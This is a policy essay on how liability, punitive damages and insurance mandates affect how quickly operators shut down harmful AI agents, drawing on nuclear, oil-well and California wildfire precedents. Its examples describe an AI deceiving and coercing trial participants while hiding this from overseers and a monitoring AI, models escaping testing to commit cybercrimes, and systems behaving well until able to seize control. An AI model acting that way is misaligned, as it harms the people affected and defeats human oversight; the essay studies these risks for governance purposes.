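Smaller cloud providers often borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, for instance, has borrowed billions of dollars through subsidiaries that own the chips. Secured lenders collect before victims do, so a provider with $2 billion of chips and $1.8 billion of loans against them has about $200 million left for victims, the same as the operator in the example. It has less if the chips have lost value since it bought them.

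Data-centre owners often put each building in a separate company, partly because lenders want a claim on that building and its rent. If that company can't pay its victims, the parent company normally loses only what it invested in it. So even a rich parent company may stand to lose no more than one building when it decides whether to cut the power.

Victims have two main ways to make the parent company pay. They can sue it for its own carelessness, which is a plausible claim if the parent's staff received the alert and controlled the off-switch. They can also ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil," which means making the owners pay the company's debts. US courts seldom do so unless the owners have abused the separate company, for example by draining its bank account. Shavell thought making related parties liable would reduce risk if they had assets and could control the company that caused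 the harm. A parent that runs one control room for all its data centres meets both conditions, but an investor with a few shares does not.

Legislators could also require operators to hold a minimum amount of capital. Shavell objected that this would exclude some companies that ought to be in business. A chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of harm but cause only $100,000 on average because accidents are rare. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000. The same could happen to a small compute firm with careful customers. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets to lose, though prosecution and prison are expensive.

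### Why multiplying damages fails

When companies often escape liability, economists usually recommend raising damages to make up for it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, in addition to compensation for the victim's loss, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) describes a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak. The leak would do $6 million of damage, or $5 million if the firm changed its operations, so the change would save society $10,000 on average. If the firm pays for only one leak in four, the change saves the firm $2,500, and it would refuse to spend $5,000 on the change. Multiplying the damages by four brings the firm's saving back to $10,000.

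If the operator has a 5% chance of having to pay, the multiplier is 20. The award for $500 million of harm becomes $10 billion, so the operator's expected payment is $500 million, equal to the full harm. If the operator has $10 billion, its threshold drops to 1%, which is where society would want it.

An operator with $200 million still expects to lose only 5% of that, so its initial threshold stays at 50%. But with the multiplier, each hour of the attack adds $200 million to the possible award, so after one hour the operator has nothing more to lose. By then p has risen only to 2%, so the operator is still waiting, and from then on it has no financial reason to stop. Without the multiplier, it would have stopped after about six hours. The multiplier also weakens its reason to buy a monitor that catches attacks within an hour, since an hour of harm would already be enough to bankrupt it.

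Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain why a company's limited assets need a different remedy from its chance of escaping a lawsuit. That chance reduces expected damages by the same proportion whatever the harm, so courts can offset it by multiplying damages. Limited assets cap the damages a company can pay, and a multiplier only makes the company reach that cap at a lower level of harm. Craswell adds that larger awards may encourage owners to run companies with even less capital.

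One alternative he discusses is to set the penalty as high as the company can pay and raise the chance that it has to pay. If better logs let victims trace agents more often and raised that chance from 5% to 10%, the threshold of the operator with $200 million would fall from 50% to 25%, and that operator would stop an hour sooner.

A multiplier of 20 may also be higher than necessary for a solvent operator. The usual calculation assumes that the chance of having to pay is the same however badly the company behaves, and Craswell shows that a smaller multiplier can be enough when worse conduct is easier to catch. A long attack probably leaves more evidence than a short one. Suppose the operator has a 5% chance of paying if it stops after one hour and a 10% chance if it stops after two. Its expected damages rise from $500,000 to $2 million, so the second hour costs it $1.5 million, or 15% of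 the $10 million in harm done in that hour. A multiplier of about seven would make the operator bear the full cost of the second hour.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. After such a catastrophe, the company might be bankrupt, or there might be no working court to hear the case. He proposes charging companies for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

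Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, which makes the expected harm $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, so the company would pay $2.01 billion in total.

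Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ)

where

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, $2 billion in the example;
- Cₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and Cₜ is the total harm of the smaller, compensable kind that the company should have expected;
- Eₚ measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and Eₐ is the average of that measure over all the smaller harms.

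In the example, Cₚ/Cₜ is $100,000 divided by $10 million, or 1/100. If the injuries are all of the same kind, Eₚ/Eₐ is 1, and the formula gives $20 million.

The $2 billion award makes the company bear the full risk only if the company expects such a lawsuit every time it takes that risk. Suppose only one in ten equally dangerous systems causes a smaller harm that reveals the danger. The company then expects to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. The formula can allow for this, because Cₜ is the harm the company should have expected, which is only $1 million in this case. But Weil also suggests that juries could estimate Cₜ from the harm the system actually did, which would leave the award at $2 billion.

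### An operator that stopped late and was lucky

Suppose an agent breaks into an electricity company's network. Each hour it runs, it has a 0.2% chance of causing a blackout costing $10 billion. Its operator, which has $200 million in assets, receives a clear warning, waits five hours and then stops the agent. No blackout occurs, and the electricity company spends $2 million on repairs. Assume for simplicity that victims always win their lawsuits.

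Under ordinary damages, the operator owed $2 million. Each hour of waiting also exposed it to a 0.2% chance of losing its $200 million, an expected loss of $400,000. The same hour exposed everyone else to a 0.2% chance of a $10 billion loss, an expected loss of $20 million. If stopping the agent cost the operator $5 million, waiting an hour to learn more looked cheap to it.

Under Weil's approach, the jury would add about $100 million for the five hours of risk. The operator can pay that, although it could not have paid for the blackout. If it expects such an award, each hour of waiting costs it about $20 million, so it has good reason to shut down at once.

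For this to work, the jury has to measure the risk that the delay added. Weil instead measures the risk at the time a company decided to train or deploy the system. An award based on that decision would be the same whether the operator stopped the system after one hour or five. A cloud provider or landlord may not have made that decision, so for them only the delay makes sense to measure.

A victim also needs a valid claim for ordinary damages before a court can add punitive ones. If a company such as Hugging Face cannot sue in negligence over an intrusion that cost it only money, a court could not award punitive damages for the near miss, however dangerous it was.

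### Whether small incidents come before large ones

Weil's proposal depends on "warning shots", smaller harms that reveal a risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could be one. It shows that such incidents happen, but not how many to expect for each catastrophe.

The number of warning shots per catastrophe determines how large a catastrophe punitive damages can cover. In Weil's illustration, the damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, but only 10 times that loss if there are 10. Weil told AXRP that he understood insurance policies to top out at around $10 billion. At that limit, the damages could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe with 1,000 warning shots but only a $100 billion one with 10, which is a tenth of the harm in the clinical-trial example.

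A capable system might also give no warning because it behaves well until it can do enormous harm. Weil replied in the interview that a capable system might still reveal itself, either because it has narrow goals and doesn't care about getting caught, or because it tries to seize control too early and fails. He added that companies only need to expect that warning shots are likely. If that expectation makes them careful enough, no court has to award the damages. But he concedes that his proposal works poorly if companies have good reason to think warning shots are rare. Governments might then need to approve systems before release, as they do with drugs.

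### Whether a jury can estimate the risk

In the clinical-trial example, a defence expert who persuades the jury that the risk was 0.1% instead of 0.2% saves the company $1 billion. Craswell warned that case-by-case multipliers give both sides a reason to spend heavily arguing over probabilities, and Weil's awards would do the same.

For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, Weil would have experts estimate the chance that it was able to do so and the chance that it would try if able. If those are 2% and 10%, the risk from that route is 0.2%. The jury must use what a reasonable person would have known when the company made its decision. For a late shutdown, the agent's logs could help by showing which machines it had reached and how fast it was spreading.

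Limited assets undermine Weil's argument that errors in individual jury awards are acceptable if the awards are right on average. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion. The average award is $2 billion, but a company with $2 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so it pays either $200 million or $2 billion, an average of $1.1 billion. If every jury were accurate, it would pay the full $2 billion.

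Weil also argues, fairly, that regulation doesn't avoid this problem, because regulators need the same estimates and need them earlier, before anyone has seen how the system fails. But a rule that gives staff 30 minutes to check an alert can work with a rough estimate of the danger, whereas a punitive award doubles if the estimate doubles.

### Malice and the limit on ratios

US courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Calandrillo (2010) argues that courts should instead ask whether the defendant might have escaped liability, however innocent its conduct. Weil agrees that the current requirement fits badly with deterrence, and suggests that it survives partly because many people think punitive damages should express disapproval. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that punitive damages punish companies well, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost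 instead of the employees at fault.

The requirement may be easier to meet after a late shutdown than after a careful release that went wrong. An operator that confirmed an attack on a hospital and let it continue for hours looks reckless. It is harder to call an operator reckless if it had no monitor and didn't know about the attack, so this rule, too, can reward operators for not monitoring.

The size of the awards raises a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. Weil's $2 billion is 200 times the participants' losses. A limit of nine times those losses would be $90 million, less than 5% of the risk. Calandrillo thinks such a ceiling makes no economic sense and wants the Court to abolish it.

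The Court has allowed a much higher ratio. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. It explained that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit.

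Even an ordinary ratio of punitive damages to compensation could make a solvent operator shut down sooner. If a court in the base example added punitive damages of nine times the victims' loss, the operator would owe ten times the loss in total, and its delay would fall from 4.3 hours to one. Courts might allow far less on a loss of $500 million, since the Supreme Court has suggested a limit of one to one when compensation is already substantial. A one-to-one ratio would still shorten the delay by an hour.

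Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make the changes he wants. A state could remove the malice requirement by statute, and he thinks the advance notice a statute gives might ease the constitutional objection. But when legislatures have changed liability law, they have nearly always done so to limit lawsuits, and he said that many state legislators were afraid of opposing technology companies. At a Harvard talk in February 2026, he was still promoting punitive damages, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

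### Preventing or hiding only the small incidents

A company could respond by training its model to avoid the small harms that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil designed his formula to make this unprofitable. If the company in his example had cut the number of injured participants from 100 to 10 without making a catastrophe less likely, each would receive $200 million instead of $20 million, and the total would still be $2 billion. The company would avoid paying only if it prevented every small harm, because then nobody could sue, a danger Weil acknowledges.

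The danger is smaller for shutdowns. Stopping an agent usually ends both the harm it is doing and the worse harm it might do next, so an operator can't easily reduce one without reducing the other.

Hiding an incident is harder to prevent, because it lets the operator avoid a lawsuit without reducing the risk. The company in the clinical-trial example could offer each participant $1 million for a confidential settlement. That would cost it $100 million and save it $1.91 billion. Participants who knew what a jury might award would demand more, but many victims of an AI system won't know that they had a near miss. An operator could also hide a late shutdown by calling it routine maintenance. Larger damages make concealment more profitable, so Weil's proposal would need a strict duty to report incidents and severe penalties for failing to report them.

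Weil concedes other limits. A developer might move to a country with weaker liability, and governments that run their own AI systems respond less to lawsuits than companies do. Damages also can't stop a developer that believes a dangerous system is safe.

A near-miss award also fails if the operator can't pay it. A company with $200 million would pay less than a tenth of the $2.01 billion in the clinical-trial example, and the size of the catastrophic risk would again not affect how much it pays. Weil would therefore also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with more to lose has to agree before a dangerous system runs.

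## What insurance could require of an operator

Liability insurance helps victims collect, but it can make an operator slower to shut down its AI system. An operator with $200 million in assets and a $500 million policy could pay for all the harm in the base example, but its insurer would bear most of the loss. This weakens the operator's incentive to take care, a problem called moral hazard.

Suppose the operator pays the first $10 million of any claim and the insurer pays the rest. If the operator has a one-in-20 chance of having to pay, ignoring a real emergency costs it only $500,000 on average. A shutdown costs $5 million, so the operator never stops the agent. Without insurance, it would have stopped the agent once the chance of a real emergency passed 50%. The insurer expects to lose $24.5 million if the operator ignores a real emergency, so it would gain by paying for the shutdown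 itself once the chance of a real emergency passed about 20%.

An insurance mandate is a legal requirement to hold liability insurance before carrying on an activity. A mandate speeds up shutdowns only if insurers can get operators to act as the insurers want. Insurers could do this by setting conditions in advance, paying for shutdowns, or taking part in the response to an attack.

### Switches, drills and premiums

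American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, supervises its customers closely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that the insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on an engineering score from those inspections.

An insurer of AI operators could likewise require a working off-switch and a named person on duty who may use it without asking permission. It could also run unannounced drills, sending a simulated alert at 3 a.m. and timing how long the operator takes to stop the job. A test of the switch alone would not capture most of a delay like OpenAI's five and a half hours in July 2026.

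Insurers could charge lower premiums to operators that do well in drills. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes would cost 6–10% of the policy limit each year. A $300 million policy would then cost $18–30 million a year, and a 10% discount for passing drills would save the operator $1.8–3 million. The operator would save that money every year, whereas a lawsuit over a slow shutdown might never come.

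However, an insurer won't offer a larger discount than it expects to save. In the earlier example, a monitor that catches attacks within an hour cut expected damages from $2.5 million a year to $50,000, so an insurer paying those damages could offer a discount of up to $2.45 million. That is a big improvement for an operator with only $10 million in assets. Without the discount, the monitor would save it nothing, because an hour-long attack would already bankrupt it. But the discount still wouldn't cover a $3 million monitor, even though the monitor would prevent $49 million of harm a year, because the premium reflects only what victims can collect, which in this example is 5% of their losses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), commenting on California's AI policy, similarly argues that insurance probably won't make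 companies bear the cost of harm unless liability does.

The insurer could also refuse to pay if the operator ignored the policy's conditions. That would worry a rich operator but could leave the victims of a poor one with nothing. British motor insurance law handles this better by generally requiring insurers to pay injured victims even if the driver broke the policy's terms, then letting them try to recover the money from the driver. A similar rule would still put an operator's own assets at stake if it missed its agreed shutdown deadline.

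### Whether cyber insurance pays for a voluntary shutdown

In 2017, the fast-spreading malware WannaCry and NotPetya led several companies to take their own systems offline before the damage spread. It was often unclear whether insurance covered the lost income. *Voluntary Shutdown* (2017), a briefing from the insurance broker Marsh, found that most cyber policies did not mention voluntary shutdowns. Insurers could read many of these policies as covering only outages already caused by an attack or failure.

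Some policies now expressly cover these shutdowns. CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025), an Australian policy, reimburses income lost when a customer reasonably needs to take its systems offline to manage a "cyber event" and prevent a wider loss. A suspected attack counts, so the policy can cover a false alarm. Coalition, which also sells cyber insurance, covers voluntary shutdowns that it has agreed to, according to its *What does the Systems Failure Amendment Endorsement change*.

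Such cover reduces C, the operator's cost of stopping. Suppose the $5 million shutdown in the base example lasts 20 hours and costs $250,000 an hour, and the operator has no liability insurance.

| Shutdown cover | Operator's own cost | Operator's threshold for p | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | 20% | 4.3 hours |
| Pays for losses after the first 8 hours | $2 million | 8% | 3 hours |
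| Pays for all but $1 million if the shutdown lasts more than 8 hours | $1 million | 4% | 2 hours |

CFC's policy works like the last row of the table. Once a shutdown outlasts a period named in the policy, CFC also pays for income lost during that period. The eight-hour figure comes from a policy that Coalition (2026) arranged for an English town council, and a large operator would negotiate its own terms.

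Neither kind of cover would pay anything for a six-hour shutdown, which would cost the operator $1.5 million. The cover therefore does least for the short precautionary stops an operator needs while it checks an alert. The cover in the last row can also give the operator a reason to keep systems offline for too long. After seven hours the operator has lost $1.75 million, but if it waits until the ninth hour to restart, it bears only $1 million of the loss.

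An operator with liability insurance needs much more generous shutdown cover than one without it. If ignoring a real emergency costs the operator only $500,000 on average, as in the first example, it will shut down at a 20% chance of an emergency only if its own share of the shutdown cost is at most $100,000. An insurer that sells both kinds of cover has a reason to pay the rest, because shutdowns also reduce the damages it has to pay. But covering nearly the whole cost would encourage needless shutdowns, so the insurer would still have to check that each one was reasonable.

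The definition of an insured event may matter more than the waiting period. CFC's definition includes unauthorised access, electronic attacks and the actions of a rogue employee. If someone else's agent breaks into a cloud provider, the break-in should easily meet that definition. A developer whose own agent attacks a hospital has a weaker claim, because the developer gave the agent access to the machines it runs on. OpenAI could have argued that its agents gained unauthorised access when they took over an internal server in July, but an insurer might have replied that no outsider was involved.

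Policies also tend to protect the policyholder's own business. A policy that Marsh promoted in 2017 covered shutdowns required by law and shutdowns meant to limit the policyholder's lost income and extra expenses. An operator that stopped a profitable job to protect a stranger would struggle to qualify on the second ground. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* excludes liability to third parties from its business interruption cover and doesn't count service credits as an extra expense. An operator that owed its customers $10 million after a false alarm would have to look for cover elsewhere in its policy.

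### The insurer's part in an emergency

Coalition used to require written consent before a voluntary shutdown, but it describes an amendment that lets customers get consent by telephone. If an agent is doing $10 million of harm an hour, waiting 15 minutes for an answer still costs the victims $2.5 million. An insurer could avoid this delay by consenting in advance to any shutdown that follows an agreed trigger, such as a severe alert that staff haven't disproved within 30 minutes, and asking the operator to report the shutdown afterwards.

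Coalition's US policy form makes prompt notice a condition of cover. This shouldn't delay an engineer in shutting down a system, because the duty begins only when a senior executive learns of the incident. A more troublesome clause bars customers from admitting liability or incurring expenses without the insurer's written consent, except at their own cost. An operator can warn a hospital about an attack without admitting liability, but cautious staff may wait for a lawyer to approve the message.

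The same form gives Coalition the right to join the investigation and help plan the response. It also provides up to 72 hours of response services after the customer reports an incident. Those services would be most useful to a small cloud provider with nobody on duty overnight. A large developer's engineers know its systems better than any insurer does, so the insurer's main contribution might be someone on the call who wants the agent stopped and has no stake in the training run.

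### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that would benefit if more companies had to insure against AI risks. AIUC did not fund his paper, in which he credits the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative for support.

Trout proposes two steps for judging when buying insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. The first is to find out what makes companies careless without insurance, since an insurer can't improve on incentives that already work. The second is to ask whether the insurer would reduce that carelessness by more than its cover increases it.

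Limited assets are the best-known distortion of a company's incentives, and insurance makes the company pay a yearly premium for part of the loss it couldn't cover itself. Trout thinks insurers could also correct for the race to win customers, the hope of a government bailout, and underinvestment in safety research that rivals could copy. Founders may also be overconfident, and Trout suggests that the company most eager to build powerful agents quickly probably underestimates the danger most.

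These problems are worst for rare catastrophes that hurt strangers. Customers can avoid a product that often harms them, but a hospital can't protect itself from a developer's agent by choosing a different developer. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The attack on Hugging Face seven months later was a milder version.

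Insurance is more likely to increase harm through moral hazard when losses are small and frequent. Trout cites studies in which insurance against routine pollution sometimes made companies pollute more, whereas insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seemed to reduce harm. Insurers spend little effort on small policies and, according to people in the industry, far more on those with limits above about $100 million. Insurance can also fail to reduce harm if claims arrive decades later, as they did with asbestos, or if hiding evidence saves an insurer more money than preventing accidents.

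Trout therefore thinks that requiring many AI companies to hold about $100 million of cover against all kinds of harm would achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn what to charge only as claims came in. The largest AI companies would use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive does little to restrain the parent, because the parent controls it and bears its losses.

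Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, with limits of $2 billion or more. Captive insurers would not qualify, and insurers would need a strong financial rating. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers didn't form one, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly.

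A mutual insurer would return any surplus to its members, who would share the benefits of safety research and could lend the insurer their engineers. Members would also have a reason to monitor each other, since one developer's slow shutdown would cost them all money. But they compete fiercely, and might not want inspectors from a company partly owned by their rivals reading their logs. They also use similar technology, so a single flaw could lead to several large claims at once.

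Trout himself raises a problem with having only one insurer. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If one developer adopts a much faster off-switch, the others look more careless, and an insurer that covers all of them may have to pay more claims. The insurer could therefore discourage the improvement. Strict liability removes that incentive, which is one reason Trout thinks it works better with insurance.

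His mandate would leave out data-centre landlords and most cloud providers. Starting with developers makes sense, but many of the operators that would run out of money first would still be uninsured.

### Lessons from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw a much less hopeful lesson from cyber insurance in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. Trout's article reports several findings from their longer August 2025 paper. Cyber insurers struggle to tell which customers have good security, so they base premiums largely on easily checked traits such as company size and industry. The insurers also hire lawyers who hide damaging findings about a breach, which reduces liability but can increase the risk of harm. If AI insurers behaved the same way, a developer that halved its shutdown time would pay about the same premium as before.

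Trout accepts that pricing individual AI companies will be hard, but argues that even a crude premium makes dangerous activity more expensive, and that insurers can demand a precaution without calculating exactly how much it helps. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* partly credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s for making multi-factor authentication standard.

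Cyber insurance has been profitable, but that doesn't show that it makes customers safer. In 2017 US cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums, even though NotPetya alone caused $3 billion in insured losses. They had evidently charged enough overall, which an insurer can do without reducing any customer's risk.

Insurance conditions seem better suited to shutdown drills than to the safety of a model, because an insurer can see that nobody answered an alert for an hour without understanding how the model reasons. Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism still applies if the insurer accepts a completed questionnaire instead of running the drill.

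*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Unlike a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier, it doesn't focus on making these companies liable for harm, so it gives insurers little new liability to cover.

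### Geistfeld's objection to strict liability

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. Geistfeld argues that if AI companies also insure against those injuries, the public pays twice for much of the same protection, the second time through higher prices. Suppose strict liability prevents $20 of harm per customer each year, but duplicated insurance adds $30 to prices. Each customer is then $10 worse off.

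The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to a company's own customers. It is weaker for an attack on a stranger, who may never have bought the product or paid its higher price. Few people or companies hold enough insurance of their own to cover a catastrophe, so a narrow mandate like Trout's would duplicate less existing coverage. Health insurers can also sometimes recover their payments from the company at fault, which reduces the waste.

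### What happened when Texas required drillers to insure

The best evidence that a mandate can change behaviour comes from Texas oil and gas. Small drillers could go bankrupt and leave the state to plug their abandoned wells. A 2001 law required drillers to have outside financial backing, usually a bond, which is another company's promise to pay if the driller doesn't. The standard amounts were $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, premiums depended on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

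Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare how small and large companies responded to the law. After it took effect, small companies produced less and their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production stopped, including production from wells that may have done more harm than good.

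Boomhower's results support the idea that bankruptcy protection had encouraged careless drilling. They are less informative about emergency shutdowns, because an abandoned well is a familiar problem with a fairly predictable cost. Part of the improvement came from production moving to better companies. A similar law for AI might shift computing from small cloud providers to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can pay for more harm but would also gain market share.

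### The AI insurance market in 2026

Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. By April 2026, state insurance regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS objects that insurers are leaving the market instead of setting standards that companies could meet. An operator whose policy has such an exclusion has to pay for more of the harm itself. This strengthens its incentive to stop the AI if it has the money to pay, but the victims of an operator without the money lose a source of compensation.

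Some insurers, by contrast, are starting to cover AI risks explicitly. The town council's policy from Coalition includes an amendment that expressly addresses AI, and CFC's definition of a cyber event includes attacks that use AI. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI names four start-ups, AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, that compete to price AI risks and offer dedicated cover.

The cover available is far smaller than the losses that worry Trout. The council's policy pays at most £250,000, for a premium of £177. Most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. In late 2025 Trout thought a few specialist insurers might provide several hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes at a very high price. If the annual premium were 10% of the limit, his $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. A leading developer could afford that, but a mandate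 imposed before insurers were willing to sell the cover would amount to a ban.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover power plants. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make cover available and limit what the industry could owe. Today each large US reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every company with a large reactor must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each one it runs. Together these payments could provide about $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to address any further harm.

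The shared payments give each company a reason to care about safety at the others. If five AI developers each promised $1 billion towards the damage from any member's catastrophe, four would want to know why the fifth had ignored an alert. But the fifth would pay the same $1 billion as the others, so an AI version should charge the company at fault more.

Weil objects to capping liability for AI because the harm that worries him most would exceed any likely cap. He argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that further harm costs a company nothing when it already faces bankruptcy. Under a cap, the same would be true of a company that could have paid more. A cap could also rule out the punitive damages he wants for near misses. Trout is less worried because he doubts that liability above a high enough cap would lead companies to take many more precautions.

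The cap matters most when a company could pay far more than the capped amount. In the earlier example, an agent has a 0.2% chance each hour of causing a $10 billion blackout. An uninsured operator with $200 million risks losing $400,000 an hour on average. With a $2 billion policy, the operator and its insurer together risk $4.4 million an hour, and capping liability at $2 billion reduces this only to $4 million. For a company that could pay for the whole blackout, the same cap cuts the hourly risk from $20 million to $4 million. If a shutdown costs $5 million, that company may now prefer to wait an hour and investigate.

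A cap might still be acceptable if insurers would not offer any cover without one, as it was for nuclear power. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, and can order them to shut down even if the owner or its insurer objects.

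## How liability affected emergency shutoffs in other industries

AI companies have too short a history of lawsuits to show whether liability makes them shut systems down sooner. Electricity companies, gas pipeline owners, websites and hacked companies have faced similar decisions for decades, and their conduct is better evidence than a mathematical model with invented numbers. But regulators were usually also pressing these companies, so the effect of liability is hard to isolate.

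### California's power shutoffs

Strong wind can snap power lines or knock them together, and the sparks can set dry grass alight. An electricity company can prevent such fires by cutting the power before the wind arrives. It usually has days to decide because of weather forecasts, but it can't tell from them which line will fail, if any. When no fire starts, it is hard to know whether the shutoff was necessary.

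California utilities pay for the fires their lines start under a doctrine called inverse condemnation. A government has to pay for land it condemns to build a road, and if the road damages a neighbour's house, the neighbour can sue for compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Legal Planet's *$75k and a Dead Bird* (2026) explains how two court decisions extended this strict liability to private electricity companies. In 1999 an appeals court applied it to a fire that began on Southern California Edison's lines, partly because the state had given Edison the power to take land. In 2012 another court held Edison liable for about $75,000 after a bird was electrocuted on a pole and the fault destroyed a telephone company's equipment. Edison had installed bird guards, and nobody at the trial claimed it had been negligent.

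According to Legal Planet's *Wildfire Liability in California* (2025), the 1999 court also reasoned that a utility can raise its prices to cover the damages, which spreads the cost among everyone who benefits from the electricity. The doctrine covers only property, so the families of people who die in a fire have to rely on other claims, such as negligence. But a solvent utility whose line clearly started the fire can expect to pay for nearly all the damage to houses, so its q, the share of the harm it expects to pay, is far above the 5% in the base example.

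San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) was the first of California's three big utilities to propose shutoffs. In 2007 its equipment started a wildfire that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,500 homes, according to *Safety Standards on California Utilities*, a case study written to inform safety standards for AI companies. SDG&E agreed to pay insurers $740 million over that year's fires. In 2008 it asked the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to approve a plan for cutting power in dangerous winds. When SDG&E applied its criteria to past weather, it found that the average shutoff would have lasted 13 hours and affected 9,475 customers, according to CPUC's *Review of SDG&E's Power Shut-Off Plan*.

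The CPUC rejected the plan in 2009 because SDG&E had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs and risks to the people who would lose power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *PUC rejects San Diego utility's plan to turn off power*, one commissioner said that SDG&E could still cut the power in an emergency, but that without the regulator's backing its liability for fire damage would not be any lower. A county official called the plan "a diversion from the real problem," which she thought was SDG&E's failure to make its lines safer. Her complaint resembles Spier's point that an easy way to withdraw a product can weaken the incentive to design it well. Liability had encouraged SDG&E to prepare for shutoffs, but regulation delayed its plan by about three years, until the CPUC began allowing preventive shutoffs in 2012.

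Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest utility, faced the same liability and did much less. *Safety Standards on California Utilities* says it resisted stricter fire rules for most of the 2010s. When the CPUC asked it in 2012 to work out whether it needed a fire prevention plan, PG&E decided it didn't. In 2017 its equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires in Northern California. In 2018 an old PG&E line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing up to $30 billion in claims.

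That October, PG&E cut power on a scale the state had never seen. Two rounds of shutoffs, on October 9–12 and from October 23 to November 1, affected 1.67 million customers, or more than 4 million people, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Telephones, petrol pumps, lifts, traffic lights and some water pumps stopped working. PG&E failed to give advance warning to about 50,000 customers and to 1,100 customers enrolled in a program for people with medical needs, according to KTVU's *CPUC fines PG&E $106M for 2019 shutoffs, website unavailability*.

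Within days, the president of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) told PG&E to aim to restore power within 12 hours instead of 48, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019). In 2021 the commission penalised PG&E $106 million, $86 million of which customers had already received as bill credits. It also found that all three big utilities had broken its guidelines in many of their 2019 shutoffs and had not reasonably considered the dangers of the outages. The CPUC (2021) ordered them to give up the revenue from electricity they didn't sell during future shutoffs until they could show that they weighed those dangers properly.

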